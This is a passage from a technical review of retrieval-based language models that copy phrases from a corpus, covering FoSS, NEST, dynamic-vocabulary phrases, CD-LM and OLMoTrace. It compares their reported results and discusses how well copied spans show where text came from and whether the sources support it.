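CoG and CoG-2 both learn from one chosen division of a training text into phrases at a time. Xue and colleagues argue in *Flow of Spans*, published in February 2026, that this biases a model towards particular ways of dividing text. Their model, FoSS, has much the same architecture as CoG but learns from many ways of building the same sentence out of phrases.

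All possible texts can be drawn as a map, with an arrow from one text to another wherever adding a single token or phrase to the end of the first produces the second. In a model that writes token by token, the only arrow to "The Moon rises" comes from "The Moon". If the whole sentence is also available as a phrase, a second arrow comes from the empty text. Each addition makes the text longer, so no route can return to its starting point. Mathematicians call such a map a directed acyclic graph.

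FoSS learns to move through this graph as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which is trained to produce each result with a probability proportional to its reward. If one text has a reward of 3 and another a reward of 1, the model should write the first three times as often. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes reward, so it may settle on the first text and never write the second.

In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) asked the language model GPT-J for a random whole number between 0 and 100 and gave every valid number the same reward. Standard reinforcement learning taught it to give valid numbers, but it still chose some much more often than others. GFlowNet training made it choose them almost equally often.

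The method treats probability like water flowing from the empty text to the finished ones. Let $F(s)$ be the amount that passes through text $s$. The forward probability $P_F(s' \mid s)$ is the share that goes on from $s$ to $s'$, and the backward probability $P_B(s \mid s')$ is the share of the water at $s'$ that came from $s$. Along any stretch of a route, from $s_b$ to $s_e$, working forwards and working backwards should give the same amount:

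$$F(s_b) \prod_{i=b}^{e-1} P_F(s_{i+1} \mid s_i) = F(s_e) \prod_{i=b}^{e-1} P_B(s_i \mid s_{i+1}).$$

Training minimizes the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides, which is zero when they balance. Wherever a text can end, the flow that leaves the graph there must equal the text's reward, so $R(s) = F(s)\,P_F(\text{stop} \mid s)$. FoSS uses this equation to replace $F$ with quantities it can compute. It checks the balance only between points where the text consists of complete sentences, since a reward for half a sentence would mean little.

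Xue and colleagues fix the backward probabilities in advance, giving equal shares to every token or phrase that could have come last. The Moon example shows what this does. "The Moon rises" could end with "rises" or be a single phrase, so each possibility gets half. "The Moon" also has two possible last steps, so its half divides again. The three routes should then carry these shares:

| Route | Probability in the example | Share of the total | Share after balancing |
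|---|---|---|---|
| The → Moon → rises | 0.06 | 55% | 25% |
| The Moon → rises | 0.03 | 27% | 25% |
| The Moon rises | 0.02 | 18% | 50% |

If the total stayed at 0.11, the probability of copying the whole sentence would rise from 0.02 to 0.055. Splitting the probability equally at every step spreads it over more ways of cutting the sentence, but gives more of it to routes with few steps, and therefore to long phrases.

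The graph records only the words, so two copies of "a powerful message" from different documents lead to the same text, and balancing the flow doesn't favor the copy from the document about flag burning. FoSS addresses where to cut text into phrases, but it does no more than CoG to determine which source to copy from.

### What FoSS learns to write

The reward for a text $s$ that continues an opening $c$ is

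$$R(s) = p_{\text{LM}}(s \mid c)^{\alpha} \; p_{\text{PM}}(s)^{1-\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The first factor is the probability that a fine-tuned GPT-2 gives to the continuation. By itself it would favour dull, repetitive text. The second is a score between 0 and 1 from another GPT-2, which Xue and colleagues trained to prefer human continuations to those of an early version of FoSS. Neither factor checks facts or sources.

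FoSS starts with training texts cut into phrases by CoG's rule, with random early stops that give each text several different cuts. After the first pass, 80% of the routes it trains on are ones it has just generated, and the rest are replays of earlier routes. It can choose any run of two to eight tokens from the documents it has retrieved.

Xue and colleagues repeated the three experiments from the CoG paper. These are the MAUVE scores with sampling, including versions of FoSS that lack one part of the reward.

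| System | WikiText-103 | Legal text | WikiText-103, larger corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned on WikiText-103 | 23.43 | 25.21 | 23.43 |
| CoG | 26.14 | 28.14 | 26.97 |
| GFlowNet training on single tokens | 29.61 | 28.62 | – |
| FoSS, no human-preference score | 28.25 | 30.49 | 29.81 |
| FoSS, no language-model score | 29.09 | 29.79 | 29.53 |
| FoSS | 31.65 | 32.17 | 33.79 |

FoSS beats CoG by 5.5 points on WikiText-103, but the more revealing comparison is with a model trained on single tokens, which uses the method of Hu and colleagues with FoSS's reward and copies nothing. It scored 29.61, about three quarters of the way from GPT-2 to FoSS. Even on legal text, it scored slightly higher than CoG, which could copy from a legal corpus.

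Xue and colleagues present a version of FoSS "without DAG" (directed acyclic graph) as a test of whether multiple routes help. They removed all phrases during training, which eliminated copying as well as multiple routes, and this version's MAUVE scores are identical to those of the single-token model. The paper doesn't include a FoSS that keeps its phrases but learns from one fixed way of cutting each text, which would have isolated the effect of the routes.

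On WikiText-103, the reward matters more than the phrases. Dropping either part of the reward lowers FoSS's score by 2.6 to 3.4 points, while dropping all the phrases lowers it by 2.0. The phrases matter more on legal text, where dropping them lowers the score by 3.6 points and dropping either part of the reward lowers it by 1.7 to 2.4. This makes sense, because a legal corpus supplies wording that a model trained on Wikipedia lacks.

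MAUVE also favors this method, because part of the reward comes from a model trained to recognize human text. Xue and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 compare pairs of continuations for fluency, coherence, informativeness and grammar, showing each pair in both orders. On WikiText-103, GPT-4 preferred FoSS in 55% of cases and the single-token model in 16%. On legal text, it preferred FoSS in 49% and the single-token model in 27%. These comparisons are better evidence that phrases help than the MAUVE scores are, although GPT-4's instructions did not mention accuracy.

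The abstract of *Flow of Spans* reports an improvement of "up to 12.5%" over an ordinary model. This is a difference of 12.5 points in the experiment with the larger corpus, and the baseline is a GPT-2 that got worse when trained on that corpus. Against the GPT-2 trained only on WikiText-103, the difference is 10.4 points. The paper also describes FoSS as consistently better with the larger corpus than with the smaller one, but this is true only with sampling. With greedy search, its score fell from 30.78 to 27.88, much as CoG's did.

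FoSS kept improving as its prefix encoder grew from the smallest GPT-2 to the largest. It also improved with more training text, and with only 0.47% of the WikiText-103 training set it outscored fully trained versions of CoG and GPT-2. However, the models that supply the reward were also trained on WikiText-103. If their training included all of it, FoSS benefited indirectly from far more than 0.47% of the text.

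One pass through the training data took 10.5 hours for FoSS on eight graphics processors, compared with 9.25 hours for the single-token model. FoSS generates text about as fast as GPT-2, partly because it retrieves documents only once per passage. The available phrases therefore stay the same even if the passage changes topic.

None of this made FoSS much better at answering questions. On the five tests that Cao and colleagues used, its largest gain over a fine-tuned GPT-2 was on OpenBookQA, where it scored 26.20% to GPT-2's 22.71%. It scored 24.63% on ARC-Challenge and 25.27% on Med-USMLE, both again about what guessing would achieve, and on MedMCQA it scored slightly below CoG.

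CoG scored 24.29% on OpenBookQA in Xue and colleagues' tests, but 35.47% in those of Cao and colleagues. The untuned GPT-2 scored 22.67% in both papers, so the questions were probably the same. CoG may have had a different corpus or training text, but Xue and colleagues don't discuss the gap. Until someone explains it, CoG-2's 12.8-point gain on OpenBookQA is weak evidence that copying phrases improves a model's knowledge.

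## Adding copied spans to an ordinary language model

CoG, CoG-2 and FoSS learn to copy through training, and nearly all their published results come from versions built on GPT-2. Adding the same ability to a large chat model would require training that model again. Several later designs instead keep an existing model and its fixed vocabulary, and add a way to insert spans from a corpus.

The most ambitious of these is NEST, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) described in *Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding for LLM Generation and Attribution*. They added it, without further training, to the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama-2-Chat, Meta's 2023 family of chat models. NEST builds on kNN-LM, which helps predict the next token by looking at which tokens followed similar contexts in the corpus. NEST can also copy the words that came after the chosen token there.

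### How NEST finds a span

kNN-LM needs a stored vector for every token in the corpus, and the vectors have to come from the model that will use them. With a 70-billion-parameter model and all of Wikipedia, this would be extremely expensive. NEST therefore searches for passages first. Li and colleagues cut a 2021 copy of Wikipedia into about 33 million passages and indexed them both by keyword, with BM25, and by meaning. The two indexes take up about 12 GB, less than 1% of the disk space that NPM needed.

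For each prompt, NEST selects 40 passages by combining the two rankings. It runs Llama on them and stores each token together with Llama's vector for the text before it. At each step, NEST finds the 1,024 stored contexts closest to the current one and uses the tokens that followed them to predict the next token, as in kNN-LM.

kNN-LM gives the votes the same weight at every step, while NEST adjusts the weight according to how much the closest context stands out. Let $d_{\text{near}}$ be the squared distance to the closest of the 1,024 contexts and $d_{\text{far}}$ the squared distance to the furthest. Then

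$$\lambda_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{d_{\text{near}}/d_{\text{far}} - \alpha}{\tau}\right), \qquad p_M = \lambda_t\, p_{\text{LM}} + (1-\lambda_t)\, p_{\text{kNN}},$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Here $\lambda_t$ is the weight of the ordinary model, whereas $\lambda$ in the kNN-LM formula was the weight of the neighbours. Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.3 and $\tau$ to 0.1 for tasks that use Wikipedia. If the two distances are 20 and 100, $\lambda_t$ is 0.27 and the neighbours get 73% of the weight. If they are 50 and 100, $\lambda_t$ is 0.88 and the neighbours get only 12%.

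This score is purely relative, which is a weakness. Squared distances of 200 and 1,000 give the same weight as 20 and 100, even though every context is about three times further away in the first case. A useless set of passages can therefore get a lot of weight if one context is much closer than the rest.

NEST then takes the most probable token in the mixture $p_M$. If $\lambda_t$ is above 0.5, it writes that token alone. Otherwise it finds the occurrence of the token whose context is closest to the current one and proposes a span of 64 tokens starting there. Many passages may have added to the probability of the first token, but the span comes from only one of them.

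### How much of the span NEST keeps

Few 64-token spans will fit from beginning to end, so NEST adapts speculative decoding to cut them short. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them all in a single pass, which is faster than having the large model write them one by one. The standard check preserves the large model's output probabilities. NEST replaces the small model with the corpus and uses a looser check, so it changes what the large model writes.

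For the $i$-th token $w_i$ of the proposed span, the probability of acceptance is

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{p_M(w_i \mid \text{text so far})}{\gamma \, \max_w p_M(w \mid \text{text so far})}\right).$$

The text so far includes the earlier tokens of the span. The formula compares the proposed token with the mixture's most probable token at that position, and a smaller $\gamma$ makes the check more lenient. In the experiments, which used greedy search, NEST kept a token if this value was above 0.5 and cut the span at the first token that failed.

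Suppose that the text so far is "The bridge opened" and NEST proposes "in 1932 and carries trams", from a passage about a tram line. These made-up probabilities show what happens with $\gamma = 0.05$, the setting for the 70B model:

| Proposed token | Its probability | Favourite's probability | Acceptance value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | Kept |
| 1932 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | Kept |
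| and | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.8 | Kept |
| carries | 0.03 | 0.30 | 1 | Kept |
| trams | 0.004 | 0.40 | 0.2 | Cut |

NEST replaces "trams" with the most probable word under the mixture, perhaps "two", and continues from "The bridge opened in 1932 and carries two". The check rejected "trams" but kept "1932", which is the date for the tram line and may be wrong for the bridge.

The check is very lenient. At this setting, a token fails only if it is at most one fortieth as probable as the most probable token, so "and" passes with a probability of 2% when the most probable token has 50%. The limit is one four-hundredth for the 13B model and one four-thousandth for the 7B model. The check also partly depends on the corpus, because the passage that supplied the span influences the probabilities of its possible continuations.

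If all 64 tokens pass, NEST proposes the text that follows them in the corpus and keeps going until a token fails. It never copies the same stretch twice in one answer.

### Results with Llama-2-Chat

Li and colleagues compared NEST with the plain model, with a version of kNN-LM that searches the same 40 passages, and with the simplest kind of retrieval, which puts the top three passages in the prompt. Each table cell lists scores for the 7B, 13B and 70B models, in that order.

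| Method | Overlap with real text | Questions answered | Biographies | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat alone | 15.8 / 19.9 / 22.9 | 35.0 / 37.2 / 44.1 | 27.2 / 28.8 / 34.2 | 37.2 / 40.1 / 43.2 |
| kNN-LM | 23.7 / 23.7 / 26.1 | 37.2 / 38.4 / 44.9 | 30.6 / 31.1 / 36.1 | 37.6 / 40.2 / 43.2 |
| NEST | 28.4 / 29.3 / 32.6 | 37.1 / 38.4 / 45.2 | 38.9 / 35.7 / 41.6 | 40.7 / 40.0 / 43.5 |
| Passages in the prompt | 35.7 / 38.9 / 40.5 | 43.7 / 45.3 / 49.9 | 56.5 / 59.1 / 52.9 | 40.7 / 42.7 / 45.1 |
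| NEST and passages in the prompt | 35.2 / 38.6 / 40.2 | 44.1 / 45.7 / 49.8 | 55.1 / 58.4 / 59.2 | 37.4 / 42.8 / 45.1 |

The first column is ROUGE-1, which counts the words that a generated continuation of a WikiText-103 passage shares with the real continuation. The second is the percentage of responses that contain a correct answer, averaged over four question sets. The biographies column is FActScore, which splits a biography into single claims and measures how many Wikipedia supports, with a penalty for short texts. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

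NEST clearly improves on the plain model at continuing text and writing biographies. With the 70B model, ROUGE-1 rises by 42% and FActScore by 22%. But putting three passages in the prompt works much better than NEST on both tasks, and on answering questions, at every model size. Li and colleagues call NEST competitive with this method, which is too generous as a general description. On biographies, NEST achieves about 40% of the improvement from prompting with the 7B and 70B models, and less than a quarter with the 13B model.

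The continuation scores should also be read with some caution because NEST's Wikipedia corpus may contain the test passages. CoG's test with a larger corpus had the same risk of leakage.

NEST alone has little effect on MMLU scores at the two larger model sizes, where combining it with prompting helps more. With the 7B model, NEST alone helps more and the combination barely improves on the plain model, so the two entries may be swapped in the paper's table. MMLU doesn't test copying, because NEST uses only the mixed probabilities to rank the answer options.

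NEST's real advantage over prompting is on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The score is an answer's similarity to true reference answers minus its similarity to false ones. Measured with ROUGE-1, the 13B model scored 0.81 on its own, 0.98 with NEST and only 0.25 with passages in the prompt. Li and colleagues suggest that passages about astrology or myths mislead the prompted model, whereas in NEST they affect only the output probabilities. kNN-LM scored 0.95, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on copying spans.

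Combining NEST with prompting helps in a few cases, most clearly on biographies with the 70B model, where the score rises from 52.9 to 59.2. The prompted model had lost points there because it wrote shorter biographies, averaging 42 claims compared with the plain model's 59.

Li and colleagues also added NEST's parts to kNN-LM one at a time, using the 7B model and validation data. The FActScore rose from 34.8 to 41.6 with the adjustable weight, stayed at 41.6 with 64-token spans, and reached 46.8 with the check that cuts them. So more than half of the gain came from adjusting how much the model relies on the neighbours, before they added span copying.

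Copying spans matters more for speed. NEST made the 70B Llama model 1.8 times as fast at writing biographies, including search time, because the model can check a whole span in one pass. Li and colleagues measured this one prompt at a time, against a research version of Llama that they had not optimized for speed. A fairer comparison would be with a model that already uses speculative decoding. REST, one such method, also drafts from a datastore but accepts only what the model would have written anyway. Newer training-free methods for faster drafting include *Oilbird* (2026), which reuses keys that the checking model has already computed.

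One of NEST's aims is to help with facts that are rare in the training data, but later work on kNN-LM casts some doubt on this. Nishida and colleagues found that kNN-LM often fails to improve the prediction of rare tokens, however common or rare the context is. NEST's votes work in the same way, although its passage search may help by removing misleading contexts. Unlike NEST, *MLP Memory* (2025) replaces the datastore with a small network trained to imitate its votes. This saves nearly 500 GB of storage for WikiText-103 with the smallest GPT-2, but leaves no stored passage to point to.

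### Phrases as temporary vocabulary entries

In *Generation with Dynamic Vocabulary*, Liu and colleagues add phrases to the model's vocabulary instead of running a separate search alongside the model. For each prompt, their system retrieves 32 documents and collects short phrases from them. A second network turns each phrase into a vector, which the system appends to the model's input and output embedding tables. The model then uses a single softmax to choose among ordinary tokens, such as "the", and added phrases, such as "a pair of torpedo tubes".

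CoG also chooses between phrases and tokens, but it splits a chosen phrase into tokens before continuing. Here the phrase goes back into the model as a single unit, which saves steps. But the phrase "The Moon" is then a different input from the tokens "The" and "Moon", so CoG-2's shortcut for adding up the probabilities of all the ways to generate a text is no longer exact.

The phrase vectors don't depend on the surrounding text, so a phrase has the same vector in every document that contains it, and the model has no basis for choosing one document as the source. CoG can choose the occurrence whose context fits better.

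Liu and colleagues trained the phrase network and GPT-2 together on WikiText-103. They used losses for predicting phrases and tokens, like CoG's, and added one that keeps the model's predictions similar whether or not phrases are available. With greedy search, MAUVE rose from 20.47 to 25.69, the 25% improvement reported in the paper's abstract. Human graders preferred the new model's text in 57 of 100 cases and GPT-2's in 21.

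The abstract also reports a 20% reduction in latency, but with GPT-2 the time for 128 tokens fell only 10%, from 1.10 to 0.99 seconds. The 20% figure is closer to the result for TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, whose time fell from 4.92 to 3.82 seconds. TinyLlama's MAUVE score rose by only 9%, so neither model showed both of the gains reported in the abstract.

Much of the improvement may not need retrieval. Liu and colleagues also tested a GPT-2 whose vocabulary they had permanently extended with frequent word sequences from the training corpus. It scored 24.74, achieving about four fifths of the improvement seen with retrieved phrases. However, the graders preferred the retrieved phrases, by 55 to 24.

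The model looks weaker in the comparison by Xue and colleagues, which includes sampling. There, its MAUVE score on WikiText-103 is 24.34, only 0.9 points above a fine-tuned GPT-2 and below both CoG (26.14) and FoSS (31.65). On legal text, it scores 2 points below a GPT-2 trained on such text. Xue and colleagues took most of their baseline scores from earlier papers, so small differences between systems may come from different set-ups. The choice between greedy search and sampling matters more, because greedy search makes GPT-2 repeat itself and copied phrases help prevent this repetition.

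Newer models also benefit less. In *DVAGen*, a software package from the same group, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried the method on Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, two recent families of open models. The table shows MAUVE scores on WikiText-103. Where the group trained two versions, it shows the better result.

| Base model | Without phrases | With phrases | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 20.47 | 25.69 | +5.22 |
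| TinyLlama | 20.64 | 22.54 | +1.90 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 21.70 | 24.41 | +2.71 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 22.74 | 24.92 | +2.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.74 | 24.64 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.61 | 26.40 | +0.79 |

Both Qwen models also became more repetitive. They more consistently need fewer steps, since each choice covers more text (4.8 bytes instead of 3.2 for the smaller Qwen). Du and colleagues leave retrieval out of their main speed test but time it separately. With eight prompts at once, retrieval took about 7% of the total time on a GPU and about half on a CPU.

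Phrases can also carry citations. Liu and colleagues numbered the three documents supplied with each question and attached the document's number to every phrase taken from it. A phrase from the first document ends in "[1]", so the model cites that document whenever it uses the phrase. They measured recall, the share of statements that the citations fully support, and precision, the share of citations that are relevant. Adding the phrases raised TinyLlama's recall from 0.6% to 9.8% and its precision from 1.5% to 29.3%.

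That is a large improvement on a model that could barely cite, but about nine in ten statements still lacked full support. The choice of phrases mattered a great deal, as recall was only 2.9% when Liu and colleagues used grammatical units instead of arbitrary runs of words. The paper also reports that exact matches rose from 6.0% to 8.9%, but the phrases contributed little to this gain, since the same trained model got 8.8% without them.

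### Accepting a chunk by its context

NEST checks the words of a span before keeping them, but CD-LM, the method in *Chunk-Distilled Language Modeling* (Li, Livescu and Zhou, 2025), checks only the context. CD-LM stores chunks of text, each with the token just before it and the model's vector for the text before that token. In an example from the paper, the model has written "The answer to everything". CD-LM searches only the stored chunks that followed "everything" and finds "is 42", from a sentence about the ultimate question of life. The contexts are similar enough, so it inserts the whole chunk.

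CD-LM measures similarity with the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. It accepts the best match if the cosine passes a threshold, and otherwise the model writes one token as usual. This decision doesn't depend on the probabilities the model would give to "is" and "42". Because at most one chunk is available at each position, Li, Livescu and Zhou could add up the probabilities of all the ways to produce a text and report an exact perplexity, which Lan and colleagues did not do for CoG.

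The chunks can come from three places. In the first set of tests, CD-LM stored runs of tokens from a corpus that a larger model predicted with high probability. On WikiText-103, these chunks reduced the perplexity of the smallest GPT-2 from 34.8 to 22.9, compared with 32.2 for kNN-LM and 25.6 for ordinary fine-tuning. CD-LM also stored only about 30–40% as many entries as kNN-LM would. But the larger model had a perplexity of 14.5 and its predictions determined what was stored, so some of the gain comes from its knowledge and not from the corpus alone.

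Chunks can also come from the model's own earlier answers, which speeds up generation. On 80 conversational questions, CD-LM cut the time per token by 15% for Llama-2-Chat 7B, compared with 2% for REST. The test conditions were favourable, because the store already held five earlier answers to each question. A chunk from such a store technically has a source, but that source is only the model's own earlier text.

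Finally, people can supply the chunks. Li, Livescu and Zhou stored invented personal details, such as phone numbers, and asked the models about them. A 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 gave the right details 75.7% of the time with CD-LM and 46.4% when all the details were in its prompt instead. For Llama-2-Chat, the figures were 77.5% and 75.5%. Llama-2-Chat could already copy from its prompt, so CD-LM added little except shorter prompts.

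### Teaching a model to copy by itself

This raises the possibility of dropping the mechanism and training an ordinary model to copy more, as Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*. They measure copying by coverage, the share of an answer's tokens that lie in copied fragments, and by density, the sum of the squared fragment lengths divided by the answer's length, which gives more weight to long fragments. If a 20-token answer contains copied fragments of 8 and 4 tokens, its coverage is 12/20 = 0.6 and its density is (64 + 16)/20 = 4. A single 12-token fragment would give the same coverage but a density of 7.2.

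Long and colleagues studied an existing collection of answers based on retrieved passages and found that answers that copied more from the passages made fewer claims that contradicted them. They then trained a model to prefer answers that copy more. The correlation alone doesn't show that copying prevents errors, since questions that are easy to answer by quoting may also be easier to answer correctly.

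*Verifiable by Design* (Zhang, Marone and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to text that the model saw in training. The method generates pairs of answers, uses a fast lookup to see which contains more verbatim text from a trusted collection, and trains the model to prefer that answer. This increased verbatim quotation by up to 130%. *CoCoLex* (Santosh, Elkhayat and colleagues, 2025) is closer to NEST and uses a confidence score to guide copying in legal writing.

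A model trained to quote still writes one token at a time from its fixed vocabulary, so it can change a word in the middle of a quotation, and a separate program has to find the source afterwards. NEST and CD-LM insert spans whose source is already known, and they work with models that someone else has already trained.

The drawback is that the ordinary model now influences every choice. In NEST, Llama's vectors determine which contexts count as close, and its probabilities help select the first token and set where the span ends. Suppose Llama alone gives "1932" a probability of 0.9 after "The bridge opened in". NEST may still copy the year from the passage about the tram line, which then becomes the year's source, although Llama would have written the same year without it.

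## What a copied span shows about where text came from

If NEST copies the year 1932 from a passage about a tram line into a sentence about a bridge, it can correctly name the exact passage, but the year may be wrong for the bridge. Naming the passage gives the text's provenance, which is where its words came from. Readers usually also want support, meaning a source that, read in context, backs what the output says.

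CoG, CoG-2 and NEST identify the source of every phrase they copy. Fallback tokens have no source, and copying can't guarantee that the sources support the generated text, even when every word comes from a reliable document.

### A false sentence made of true phrases

In the Dune example, CoG's first copied phrase gives the film's release date. Suppose its next phrase came from an article about *CODA*, another 2021 film.

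| Text | Where it comes from | True in its source? | True in the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Dune film was released | The prompt | – | – |
| in theaters on October 22, 2021 in the United States | Article on *Dune* | Yes | Yes |
| and won the Academy Award for Best Picture | Article on *CODA* | Yes | No |

*Dune* competed for that award and lost to *CODA*. The copied phrase has a verb but no subject, so its subject changes from *CODA* in the source to *Dune* in the new sentence. The phrase's vector reflects the article around it, but CoG only compares that vector with the vector of the text so far and has no separate check that the subject is the same. The vectors for two acclaimed films from the same year could easily be close enough for CoG to choose the phrase. CoG made a real error of this kind in the storm passage, where it paired "106 km/h" with "75 mph".

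Copying longer phrases helps, but it doesn't solve the problem. A model could copy "the Great Wall is visible from the Moon" from a sentence that begins "It is a myth that". The copied phrase is a complete clause, but its source contradicts it. A single fallback token can also reverse a source's meaning. If a model copies "The film was" and "well received by critics" from a favourable review and puts the fallback token "not" between them, seven of the eight words come from the review, but the sentence means the opposite of what the review said.

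Provenance is still useful here because anyone who opens the *CODA* article will see the mistake at once. A link that showed only the matching words would be worse than no link, since it would make a false sentence look well sourced.

In Liu and colleagues' citation test, the document number on each phrase correctly identified its source by design, but only 29% of the model's citations were relevant.

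### How much of the text has a source

Lan and colleagues report the lengths of the phrases CoG copied on WikiText-103. Multiplying each length by its share of the selections shows how much of the text comes from phrases of that length, and adding the products gives an average length of 1.8 tokens with greedy search and 2.2 with sampling.

| Length in tokens | Greedy: share of selections | Greedy: share of text | Sampling: share of selections | Sampling: share of text |
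|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 32% | 43% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 22% | 22% | 20% |
| 3 | 12% | 20% | 18% | 25% |
| 4 | 6% | 12% | 9% | 16% |
| 5 | 3% | 8% | 5% | 11% |
| 6 | 2% | 6% | 3% | 8% |

It isn't clear whether the single tokens include fallback tokens. If they do, at least 68% of the greedy text and 80% of the sampled text has a source. If they don't, these figures leave out the fallback tokens, and the true shares are lower by an unknown amount.

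In training, CoG copied only phrases of three or more tokens, which suggests that most of the single tokens are fallback tokens. But two-token phrases make up a fifth of the selections, so CoG evidently copies shorter phrases too, and some of the single tokens may also be copies.

Many of these sources would tell a reader very little, such as the source of a two-token phrase like "of the". Phrases of four or more tokens supply only 26% of the greedy text and 35% of the sampled text. The Dune example is unusual because all three of its copied phrases are longer than six tokens, while the reported shares for phrases of up to six tokens already add up to 100%.

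CoG-2, from Cao and colleagues, copies more selectively, discarding any phrase with a probability below 0.4. At most two phrases can therefore remain at any step. If the threshold applies to each occurrence separately, a phrase with three sources at 0.3 each would fail, despite a total of 0.9. The threshold therefore favours phrases with one source that stands out, which makes the source more meaningful but leaves more of the text to fallback tokens.

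When Cao and colleagues varied the threshold, text quality peaked with about 89% ordinary tokens. If that is a share of selections, and the other 11% were phrases averaging three tokens, the share of the text with a source would be

$$\frac{0.11 \times 3}{0.11 \times 3 + 0.89} \approx 27\%.$$

If the 89% is a share of the text itself, only 11% of the text has a source. Either way, CoG-2 produced its best writing when most of the text had no source.

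NEST copies much more. Li and colleagues define its attribution ratio as the proportion of output tokens that come from the corpus. Across two tasks and six set-ups, this ratio ranged from 33.2% to 95.5%. The average length of a run of tokens from the same document ranged from 3.0 to 27.9 tokens. The table shows their figures for biographies alongside the FActScore results.

| Set-up | Tokens from the corpus | Average run from one document | FActScore |
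|---|---|---|---|
| NEST, 7B | 95.5% | 27.9 | 38.9 |
| NEST, 13B | 53.9% | 10.6 | 35.7 |
| NEST, 70B | 58.6% | 7.0 | 41.6 |
| NEST and passages in the prompt, 7B | 50.3% | 5.1 | 55.1 |
| NEST and passages in the prompt, 13B | 48.5% | 5.9 | 58.4 |
| NEST and passages in the prompt, 70B | 80.7% | 11.0 | 59.2 |

The 7B model with NEST took nearly all its words from Wikipedia, yet its FActScore, which measures agreement with Wikipedia, was only 38.9. Adding passages to the prompt roughly halved the copying and raised the score to 55.1. FActScore's penalty for short texts can't explain the difference, because both versions averaged about 58 claims per biography. The 7B model copied so much partly because its check on copied spans was the most lenient.

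Li and colleagues call NEST's references "accurate since it is directly taken from the corpus". The references do correctly identify where the copied text came from, but these scores show that the sources don't always support what NEST writes. Li and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that the output can contain factual errors if NEST retrieves the wrong passage or token.

### One source among thousands

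Cao and colleagues point out that a common phrase can have tens of thousands or even millions of entries in a phrase table. If CoG copies "in the United States", its source is the one entry it selected, though thousands of others would have produced the same words. The source doesn't show who wrote the phrase first, and a reader learns little from it. A long phrase that occurs in only one document has a much more informative source.

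CoG-2's frequency limits keep such phrases out of its standard table. Each remaining phrase should have several possible sources, and the table lacks the phrases whose sources would be most informative.

What counts as a source is even less clear when a model adds up probabilities. For NPM, the source of "Thessaloniki" is a list of all the retrieved occurrences, each with its own weight. For CoG-2's multiple-choice answers, the sum also includes routes that have no source. In the "The Moon rises" example, the route through fallback tokens supplied 0.06 of the total probability of 0.11, so more than half of the sentence's probability came from no document.

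Cao and colleagues present a medical question as evidence that CoG-2 is interpretable. The question describes a 16-year-old girl who has no friends, avoids family dinners and prefers to read alone. CoG-2 retrieved the correct answer, "Schizoid personality disorder", from a passage that describes a lack of interest in social relationships and a solitary lifestyle. The passage supports the diagnosis, but CoG-2 was scoring an answer that the examiners had written, and the retrieved phrase was only one way to produce it. Cao and colleagues don't report how much of the answer's probability came from that phrase.

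### Finding sources afterwards

An ordinary model keeps no record of its sources, but a separate program can search the training text for words in the model's output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The largest has 32 billion parameters, and its training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

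OLMoTrace searches this text with a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. To find the longest match starting at a given token of a response, it looks up where the words from that token onward would go in the list. The longest match must be right next to that place, so one lookup is enough. The index has 12 parts, and a lookup takes about 40 steps in each, with two disk reads per step, so each token of the response requires about 960 reads.

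OLMoTrace then drops any match that lies inside a longer one. Matches must also consist of whole words and can't run past the end of a sentence. From the remaining matches, it keeps about one for every 20 tokens of the response, choosing those whose words are least likely to occur together by chance. It estimates that probability by multiplying the tokens' frequencies. Three tokens that each make up 1% of the text give a probability of one in a million, while two that each make up 0.001% give one in ten billion, so a short match with rare words can be chosen over a longer one.

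Finally, it retrieves up to ten documents for each match, picking ten at random if there are more, and ranks them with BM25. On 98 conversations, with responses averaging 458 tokens, the search took 4.5 seconds on average. GPT-4o rated 63% of the top-ranked documents as relevant, but it was instructed to judge each document's topic, not whether the document supported the response.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, goes further, describing the method as "attribution of memorised content". A match shows that the words occur in the training text, but the model might have produced them anyway.

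A model that copies by design also records which entry it selected. Suppose OLMo and CoG both write "won the Academy Award for Best Picture". OLMoTrace would find the same documents containing the phrase whether OLMo had memorized it or composed it afresh. CoG's record can identify the entry it copied, which shows where the words came from but gives the claim no more support than OLMoTrace does.

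The record also still shows sources when changes to the text make a search fail. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke a long match into short ones that many documents shared, so the true source no longer ranked first. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on those longer than 15 it scored 30 to 45 points below another method on a 100-point measure of how highly the true source ranks. A copying model that wrote the new names with fallback tokens would still have a source for each piece of code around them.

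OLMoTrace has the advantage of covering the text that trained the model. CoG's sources all come from its reference corpus, so they leave out the web text that GPT-2 originally learned from, even though that text helped determine which phrases CoG prefers. A search like OLMoTrace's could also complement CoG by looking for matches to the words that CoG writes with fallback tokens.

### Withdrawing text and crediting its owners

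If a model retrieves text from a separate store, the text's owner can have it removed without retraining the model. *SILO Language Models* (Min, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) introduces SILO, a model designed to allow such removal by keeping copyrighted text in a datastore rather than in its training data.

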